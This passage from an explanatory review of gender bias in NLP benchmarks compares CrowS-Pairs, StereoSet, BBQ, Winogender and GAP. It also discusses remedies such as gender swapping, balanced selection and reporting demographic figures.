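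| attitudes and beliefs, such as women being too emotional for science | 43.5% | 34.8% | 0.48 |
| roles and behaviors, such as jobs and household duties | 22.0% | 53.5% | 0.30 |
| physical characteristics, such as being delicate | 11.7% | about 5% | 0.51 |

More than half of the CrowS-Pairs items are about what women and men do, compared with less than a quarter of the StereoSet items. A model that had learned stereotypes about housework but not about personality could therefore look more biased on CrowS-Pairs than on StereoSet.

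To test whether this mattered, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used both sets to score 19 versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, including some that other researchers had modified to reduce bias. With the original items, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.33. Editing the items raised it to 0.45. They then weighted the items so that all four categories counted equally, which raised the correlation to 0.67. A second scoring method gave a similar rise, from 0.35 to 0.57.

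A version of BERT (base) given extra training on gender-swapped text scored 49.5% on CrowS-Pairs, almost exactly the ideal of 50%, but 61.5% on StereoSet. A developer who ran only CrowS-Pairs might have concluded that the bias was gone.

The increase in correlation from 0.45 to 0.67 is uncertain. With 19 models, a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.75, and one of 0.67 with about 0.3 to 0.86. Several of the 19 are also variants of the same model, so they aren't independent. Reweighting also makes the scores depend heavily on a few items. The published shares imply that CrowS-Pairs has only 13 items about personality and 9 about physical characteristics, and those 22 items determine half the reweighted score.

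The categories overlap, and one person assigned them. Under the guidelines, an ambiguous item counted as a role rather than an attitude, and as an attitude rather than a trait, which affects each category's share. Even within roles and behaviors, the largest category in CrowS-Pairs, the two tests agreed only weakly, so an unequal mix of stereotypes can't fully explain their disagreement.

### Harmless changes that alter the result

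In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2023) changed two template-based tests, Winogender and BiasNLI, in ways that should have had no effect on a model's social bias. A BiasNLI item might pair the premise "The doctor bought a bagel" with the hypothesis "The man bought a bagel". The right label is neutral, and the more often a model chooses it, the lower its measured bias.

Adding "not" to both sentences doesn't change the right label, since a doctor who didn't buy a bagel may or may not be a man. But it lowered the measured bias of one older model from 41.6 to 13.4 and changed its rank relative to a version of RoBERTa. Selvam and colleagues also drew 100 random samples of the occupations, each a tenth of the full list. For three of the models, the score ranges overlapped so much that their ranking often depended on the sample.

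Researchers edited Winogender sentences by replacing verbs with synonyms or adding adjectives and short clauses. In one item, a model linked "he" and "she" to different people when an electrician "warned" a homeowner, but not when the electrician "cautioned" the homeowner. SpanBERT, a version of BERT, looked less biased than a small question-answering model on the original sentences, but more biased after the researchers added an adjective before the occupation.

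These tests must therefore partly measure a model's trouble with particular words and sentence structures. Crowd-written tests may be less vulnerable because hundreds of people wrote the sentences, so quirks of wording could partly average out. Selvam and colleagues recommend more varied sentences for much the same reason. They didn't test CrowS-Pairs or StereoSet, though, and varied wording wouldn't correct a skew toward one kind of stereotype.

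### Asking the question both ways

The design of BBQ corrects for several distortions that CrowS-Pairs allows. Parrish and colleagues wrote its items themselves and used crowd workers only to check them. They paired each context with a negative question and a non-negative one. For example, an invented item about the stereotype that girls are bad at math, which BBQ covers, could begin, "A girl and a boy got their math tests back." The negative question would be "Who did badly?" and the non-negative one "Who did well?" The right answer to both is that it can't be determined from the text.

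The bias score counts the answers that name a person:

$$s = 2 \times \frac{\text{answers that fit the stereotype}}{\text{answers that name a person}} - 1$$

A score of 1 means every such answer fits the stereotype, −1 means every one goes against it, and 0 means an even split. For contexts that leave the answer open, Parrish and colleagues multiply the score by the model's error rate, so a model that rarely guesses gets a score near zero. The table omits that step and shows three models that always name somebody.

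| The model's habit | "Who did badly?" | "Who did well?" | Score on the negative question | Score on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| follows the stereotype | girl | boy | 1 | 1 |
| always names the girl | girl | girl | 1 | 0 |
| always names the boy | boy | boy | −1 | 0 |

If BBQ asked only the negative question, a model that always named the girl would look completely biased. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which adapts BBQ to the Philippines, gives the same reason for including both questions. BBQ also varies the order of the two people, so a tendency to name whoever comes first cancels out too.

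Other contexts add a sentence that gives the answer. The girl did badly in half of them and the boy in the other half, so a model can't score better by following the stereotype.

In the first version of *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a bias test for Bangladesh, each template produced four items whose text left the answer open and four whose text settled it. The facts matched the stereotype in all of the settled items. The makers then added four items per template with the facts reversed. A model that always followed the stereotype would get all of the original settled items right, but only half of the settled items in the combined set.

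Reversing the facts doesn't always work. BanglaBBQ excluded twelve templates from the second version because either the question assumed something that fitted only the stereotyped person or the reversed answer was strained.

### Uneven pronouns in Winogender

In one Winogender sentence, a cashier tells a customer that "his card was declined", and in the paired sentence the cashier says that "his shift ended soon". The reader has to decide whether "his" refers to the cashier or the customer.

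Winogender uses some pronoun forms far more often than others. Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024), in *WINOPRON*, counted the forms in its 120 templates (leaving out the versions that replace the second person with "someone"). They also built a new test, WinoPron, with 120 templates for each form. The last column of the table gives the WinoPron accuracy of FLAN-T5-xl, one of the two best models they tried.

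| Form | Winogender templates | WinoPron templates | Accuracy of FLAN-T5-xl |
|---|---|---|---|
| "he", "she" | 89 | 120 | 94.3% |
| "him", "her" | 4 | 120 | 81.9% |
| "his", "her" | 27 | 120 | 89.3% |

All nine models did worse on the new test, by about 10 points on average. Gautam and colleagues also corrected errors and wrote many new sentences, so the drop isn't due only to the balance of pronouns. But every model did worst on "him", "her" and their equivalents, which Winogender hardly tests. Gautam and colleagues suspect that frequency is part of the reason, since "him" appears only about half as often as "he" or "his" in large training collections.

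This imbalance limits what a Winogender score covers. It doesn't directly favor men or women, because every template comes with each gender's pronoun. But the small gender gap that Sakaguchi and colleagues found after training on WinoGrande, for example, is mainly a result about "he" and "she", since four templates are far too few to show whether a model treats "him" and "her" differently.

Gautam and colleagues also tried to separate bias from inability to do the task. They looked only at pairs of sentences that a model could solve with at least one set of pronouns, and counted a failure with another set as a likely sign of bias. By this measure, SpanBERT's bias differed between "he" and "she", and also between forms of the same pronoun, such as "him" and "his".

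## Ways to prevent or repair a disparity

Dataset makers can address a disparity before anyone writes an item, while they select items, or after the text is finished. Adding a gender-swapped copy of every item is the most thorough remedy because it removes all three disparities, but it breaks some items, and a model can still learn stereotypes through words that aren't gender cues. Selecting equal numbers of items about women and about men is simpler, but the two groups can still differ in topic and difficulty.

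| Remedy | Representation gap | Gendered association | Gender-answer correlation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| asking writers to avoid bias | unclear | unclear | unclear | almost nothing |
| assigning a gender before writing | removes it | leaves it | leaves it | less freedom for writers |
| neutral names and pronouns | removes it | removes it | removes it | no women or men in the data |
| more writers | evens out personal habits | evens out personal habits | evens out personal habits | recruitment and training |
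| selecting equal numbers | removes it | leaves it | removes it only if the numbers are equal within each label | discarded items |
| adding swapped copies | removes it | removes it | removes it | twice the items, some of them faulty |

### Instructions and assigned names

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) had crowd workers write 12,000 short stories in which a character pursues a goal once morally and once immorally, and told them to avoid offensive and biased language. The paper reports the writers' gender but not the characters', so it is unclear whether the instruction affected gender disparities in the stories.

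Another of their instructions told workers to avoid morally charged words such as "praised" or "steal" when describing actions, so that single words wouldn't reveal which action was the moral one. Its effect was narrow, because the workers tended to give moral actions happy consequences and immoral actions unhappy ones. A model that saw an action together with its consequence could tell whether the action was moral with 98% to 99% accuracy.

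A rule that a reviewer can check, such as WinoGrande's requirement that both people in an item have the same gender, seems more promising than a general request. Benchmark makers can also assign the gender, for example by giving half the workers the name Maria and the other half Mark. This guarantees equal counts, but workers may still write stereotyped sentences, such as ones that place Maria in a kitchen. Assigning the names at random would at least let the makers measure how much the name affects what workers write.

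Benchmark makers can avoid that reaction by adding names after the text is finished. *GG-BBQ* (2025), a German bias test, fills its templates from lists of male, female and unisex names common in Germany. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of ChatGPT as a hiring manager, took 25 gender-neutral names from US census data and paired each with "(she/her)", "(he/him)" and "(they/them)" in turn. If every text appears with every gender, all three disparities disappear. But the text then has to make sense for anyone, which rules out many everyday stories.

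### Gender-neutral names in Social IQa

Social IQa is a set of 37,588 multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. In *Social IQA*, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) started from event descriptions such as "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor". Crowd workers replaced the placeholders with names and filled in the blanks. Other workers then expanded each sentence into a longer context and wrote answers.

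Most names in the published examples, such as Alex, Jordan, Robin, Kai and Sydney, suit either gender. The paper gives no rule for choosing names, so it is unclear whether the researchers asked for neutral ones.

Pronouns often reveal a character's gender even when the name is neutral. In one example Alex spills "the food she just prepared", and in another Kai fetches Carson's tools "for him". The pronoun for Sydney and Aubrey is "they". Neutral names therefore can't prevent any of the three disparities unless the benchmark's makers also set a rule for pronouns. Using "they" for everyone would remove the disparities, but the benchmark could then no longer test how a model handles "he" and "she".

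*Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) describes Social IQa's characters as completely generic and interchangeable, so changing a character's name should almost never change the right answer. Dataset makers could therefore assign new names at random, even after the questions are finished.

An, Li and colleagues (2022) used this property in *SODAPOP* to test a BERT model fine-tuned on Social IQa. They inserted 220 names into 50 contexts, each paired with the question of how one would describe the person, and generated wrong answers that differed from the right one by up to three words. They then recorded which words led the model to choose a wrong answer for each name.

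From that record alone, a clustering program could tell female names from male ones with 98% accuracy for names typical of white Americans, 70% for Hispanic names, 58% for Black names and 52% for Asian names, where chance is 50%. So a name can affect a model's answers even when it is irrelevant to the question. BERT probably learned much of this in pretraining, since its internal representations already grouped names by gender. An and colleagues also found that models still treated names differently after four kinds of debiasing, including one that trains on swapped text.

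### More writers with fewer items each

Spreading the work over more people makes a dataset less dependent on any one person's habits. If *s*ᵢ is the share of items that writer *i* produced, personal habits affect the overall share of "he" about as much as they would with *n* equally productive writers:

$$n = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

CommonsenseQA had 132 writers, but five of them wrote about 70% of it, so the effective number of writers, *n*, is at most about 10. If all 132 had written the same number of items, about 84 each, their personal habits would have caused less than a third as much random variation.

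Hiring more writers would not remove habits that most people share, such as writing "he" by default, and it would cost more in training. Emelin and colleagues put workers through a qualification round and gave them personal feedback, an expense that is harder to justify for someone who will write only 20 items.

### Selecting equal numbers: GAP

GAP is the best-known example of balancing by selection. In *Mind the GAP*, Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) set out to test whether systems can work out which of two people a pronoun refers to. They searched Wikipedia for passages with two names of the same gender and a pronoun that could refer to either. Crowd workers didn't write these passages, but the method would work for any large pool of items.

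Webster and colleagues' search found nine masculine passages for every feminine one. They sampled feminine passages at a higher rate until the numbers were equal, and chose 8,604 passages for labeling. Half of those is 4,302 feminine passages, and finding that many at a ratio of nine to one takes about 43,000 raw passages, so this remedy requires a large supply of text.

Three raters then labeled each pronoun as referring to name A, name B, both or neither, or said they weren't sure. They chose "both" for 1,016 passages. Many of these were about women, who appeared under two names more often than men did, such as a maiden name and a married name, or a character's name and the actor's. In one passage, "She" follows a sentence about the soap opera character Ruby Buckton, played by Rebecca Breeds.

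Webster and colleagues removed such passages because they aren't ambiguous in the intended way. This upset the gender balance, so they discarded masculine passages to restore it. After further filtering, 4,454 passages remained, about half of those the raters had labeled. Anyone who balances a dataset before the last quality check may have the same problem, because the check can remove more items of one gender.

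Equal numbers didn't make the two halves equally difficult. *The Gap on GAP* (2020) counted the names in each passage and measured how far the right one was from the pronoun:

| Average per passage | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|
| personal names | 5.55 | 6.30 |
| position of the right name, counting names outward from the pronoun | 1.86 | 2.32 |

Feminine passages therefore contain more wrong candidates, and the right one is farther from the pronoun. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* describes the difficulty as comparable for the two genders, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. Gender associations also remain, since Webster and colleagues noticed that many of Wikipedia's feminine pronouns refer to film and television characters.

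*Counter-GAP* (2023) gives each passage counterparts that differ from it as little as possible. One system's accuracy gap between masculine and feminine passages was much smaller on this set than on GAP. The new passages came from fiction, and when they were used without their counterparts, the gap was larger again and in the opposite direction from GAP's. A gap on a set that balances only the number of masculine and feminine passages may therefore reflect the passages more than the model.

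### The gender swap

A gender swap replaces gendered words with their counterparts from a list of pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "mother" and "father". Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, used a swap to repair the training data of systems that link pronouns to people. The data came from OntoNotes, which is also a corpus of existing text. More than 80% of the people it refers to with gendered pronouns are male, and male mentions are more than twice as likely as female ones to include a job title.

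Zhao and colleagues had five crowd workers decide whether each phrase in part of the corpus indicated a gender and, if it did, rewrite it for the other gender. The researchers derived replacement rules from these rewrites, using the most frequent one when workers disagreed.

Swapping genders required a special rule for "her", because it becomes "him" in "I met her" but "his" in "I read her book". A program that identifies parts of speech can usually tell these apart, although "I saw her duck" is ambiguous without more context. Changing only the pronoun in "John went to his house" would give "John went to her house", which suggests a second person. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced every name with a code, and the swapped sentence became "E1 went to her house".

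They then trained on the original and swapped text together. The table shows results for a neural system on the development set of WinoBias, their own bias test. Each gap is the difference in F1 between items that fit a job stereotype and items that go against it.

| Training | F1 on OntoNotes | Gap, items that need general knowledge | Gap, items that need only grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| original text | 67.7 | 26.6 | 13.5 |
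| names replaced with codes | 66.4 | 21.3 | 16.1 |
| codes and swapped copies | 66.2 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| codes, swapped copies and debiased word vectors | 66.3 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the system, carry biases from the text they were built from. With all three changes, the gaps nearly vanished. Performance on the ordinary task fell by 1.4 points, almost all of it from removing the names.

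This is good evidence that swapping can work, but it comes from a 2017 system. Swapped copies had mixed effects on the pretrained inference models that Sharma and colleagues tested, and swapped training data made little difference on FairytaleQA.

#### Names

Training on codes creates a mismatch with real text, which contains names. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) points out that a system trained this way can still encounter names correlated with gender once people use it.

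*It's All in the Name* (2019) also swaps names. It pairs the 2,500 most frequent American names of each gender, matching them by how common they are and how strongly they indicate a gender. If a very common male name were replaced with a rare female one, the rare name would appear almost only in formerly male contexts and would become the new marker of those contexts. If "Taylor" were paired with a name that only men have, the swap would change the strength of the gender cue as well as its direction.

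#### Adding copies or swapping at random

Makers can keep each original and add its swapped copy, or toss a coin for each item and keep only one version. Take four invented items in which the pronoun predicts the answer perfectly:

| Item | Label | Original | With every swap added | After one set of coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baked until three; done by two? | no | she | she, he | she |
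| painted until six; done by five? | no | she | she, he | she |
| cycled until noon; done by one? | yes | he | he, she | he |
| read until four; done by five? | yes | he | he, she | she |

Once every swap is added, "she" and "he" each appear in two items labeled "no" and two labeled "yes", so the pronoun does not predict the label. Each activity also appears once with each pronoun.

The coin tosses in the last column changed only the fourth item. "He" still always goes with "yes", and two of the three "she" items are labeled "no". Only six of the 16 possible outcomes make the pronoun independent of the label, and in two of those all four items have the same pronoun. On average, half the items with each label will have "she", but the share in a particular dataset can differ.

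Choosing each item's pronoun by coin toss leaves little overall imbalance in a large dataset. With 10,000 items, the share of "she" will usually be within one percentage point of half. Rare words can still be unbalanced. If "welder" occurs in ten items, there is about an 11% chance that at least eight of them will have the same pronoun.

Adding every copy avoids this but doubles the size of the dataset without doubling the information, since a model usually gives the same answer to both versions of an item. Anyone calculating a margin of error should therefore treat the two versions as a pair. Both should also go in the same part of the dataset, so that a model isn't trained on one and tested on the other.

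#### Items that don't survive the swap

Some sentences make sense for only one gender. *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover* (Thakur, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a woman who needs to see a gynecologist, and items about pregnancy have the same problem. Benchmark makers can leave the gender in such items unchanged, but these items will then stay almost entirely about women, which is reasonable for a medical benchmark.

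Swapping gendered words can make questions about historical people unanswerable. The answer to "Which queen succeeded Mary I?" is Elizabeth I, but changing "queen" to "king" leaves the question with no correct answer. For benchmarks such as SQuAD, selecting more passages about women is therefore a better remedy.

Swapping also changes only the words on the swap list, and a list of male and female pairs adds no nonbinary people. Neutral replacements are an alternative. Thakur and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 100 Wikipedia passages in which they had replaced gendered words with phrases such as "he or she". On StereoSet, the model's preference for stereotypes fell from 60.3% to 58.0%, but the share of cases in which it ranked a meaningful word above a meaningless one also fell, from 84.2% to 78.7%. Thakur and colleagues attribute this second drop to odd-sounding sentences and advise against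 making such replacements throughout a dataset. With single neutral words, such as "they" for "he", that share fell less, but the preference for stereotypes didn't fall.

### Balanced data and biased models

The main objection to balancing comes from image recognition. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, studied models that name the objects or activities in photos. They measured leakage, which is how well a program called an attacker can guess the gender of the person in a photo from its labels alone:

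$$\lambda_D = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(Y_i) = g_i]$$

Here *Y*ᵢ is the set of labels for photo *i*, *g*ᵢ is the person's gender, *f* is the attacker, and the bracketed term is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The attacker's data had equal numbers of women and men, so random guessing would score 50%. Model leakage is the same measure with the model's output in place of the correct labels.

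A model that makes mistakes at random should leak less than the correct labels do. Wang and colleagues therefore added random errors to the labels until they were as inaccurate as the model's predictions, and measured leakage again. They define bias amplification as the model's leakage minus the leakage of these altered labels.

| Dataset | Men | Women | Leakage from labels | Leakage from model | Amplification, in points |
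|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 16,225 | 6,601 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 3,078 | 3,078 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 14,199 | 10,102 | 68.3% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 7,342 | 7,342 | 54.0% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

Balancing each label between women and men made the labels almost uninformative about gender, but gender could still be predicted from the models' outputs, and amplification didn't fall. Balancing also required discarding nearly three quarters of the COCO photos, and the F1 score for recognizing objects fell from 53.8 to 42.9.

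Wang and colleagues attribute the disparity to things in the photos that nobody labeled. Suppose as many men as women are cooking, but children often appear in the cooking photos. A model may learn to associate children with cooking. Since children appear more often with women overall, the model will then predict cooking too often for women.

A text dataset can still produce a gender disparity after a gender swap if topic predicts the label. Among the invented hypotheses split by topic, those about domestic scenes were contradictions more often than the others. Adding swapped copies would put equal numbers of women and men in those scenes, but mentioning a kitchen would still predict the contradiction label. If the model later read ordinary text in which more women than men are in kitchens, it would wrongly label more statements about women than about men as contradictions. To prevent this,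 dataset makers would also have to break the link between topic and label.

Wang and colleagues took the idea of leakage from Elazar and Goldberg, who used it in removing demographic information from models' internal representations of text. Leakage is also easy to measure in a text benchmark's labels. In the invented dataset where 40% of "she" hypotheses and 34% of "he" hypotheses were contradictions, an attacker who knew only whether a hypothesis was a contradiction would guess the pronoun correctly 53% of the time, given equal numbers of each. Leakage from the labels of balanced COCO is about the same, so low leakage from labels does not guarantee low leakage from a model.

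### Reporting what remains

Publishing figures lets users decide whether a dataset suits their purpose, though it doesn't remove a disparity. A yes/no benchmark could be published with counts of "yes" and "no" answers for items with only female cues, only male cues, both, singular "they", and no cue. Those ten numbers would cover two of the three disparities. The third, gendered associations, would need a separate list of words or topics.

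Moral Stories shows that reporting writers' demographics is feasible. Its paper includes a data statement, a standard form for describing who produced a dataset and how. Of the 130 writers, 49.2% were female, 47.7% were male and 2.3% chose "other"; 76.9% were white and 98.5% lived in the United States. These are percentages of writers, and calculating each group's share of the stories would require anonymous writer IDs.

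Such reporting was still uncommon among the popular benchmarks in the 2025 audit, and none of their papers gave the annotators' gender. Kraft and colleagues reported that their own annotators were 25 to 60 years old, came from five countries, and were about one third female. They call for stricter standards of documentation and representation. They also cite a 2024 assessment in which Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks on criteria including design, documentation and maintenance, and found that results were often hard to reproduce or interpret.

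For test scores, Webster and colleagues report F1 separately for masculine and feminine pronouns, along with the ratio of feminine to masculine. Two of the systems they tested show why this is useful:

| System | Overall F1 on GAP | Masculine | Feminine | Ratio on GAP | Ratio on OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiseman et al. (2016) | 64.2 | 68.4 | 59.9 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Lee et al. (2017) | 64.7 | 67.2 | 62.2 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

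The overall scores are almost equal, but the newer system is better on feminine pronouns and worse on masculine ones. On OntoNotes the order of the ratios is reversed, so a ratio describes a system only on one test. Splitting results by stereotype can reveal more than splitting them by gender. Parrish and colleagues' BBQ asks each question in two versions, one where the right answer fits the stereotype and one where it contradicts it. On gender items, they found that most models were over five points more accurate when the answer fitted.
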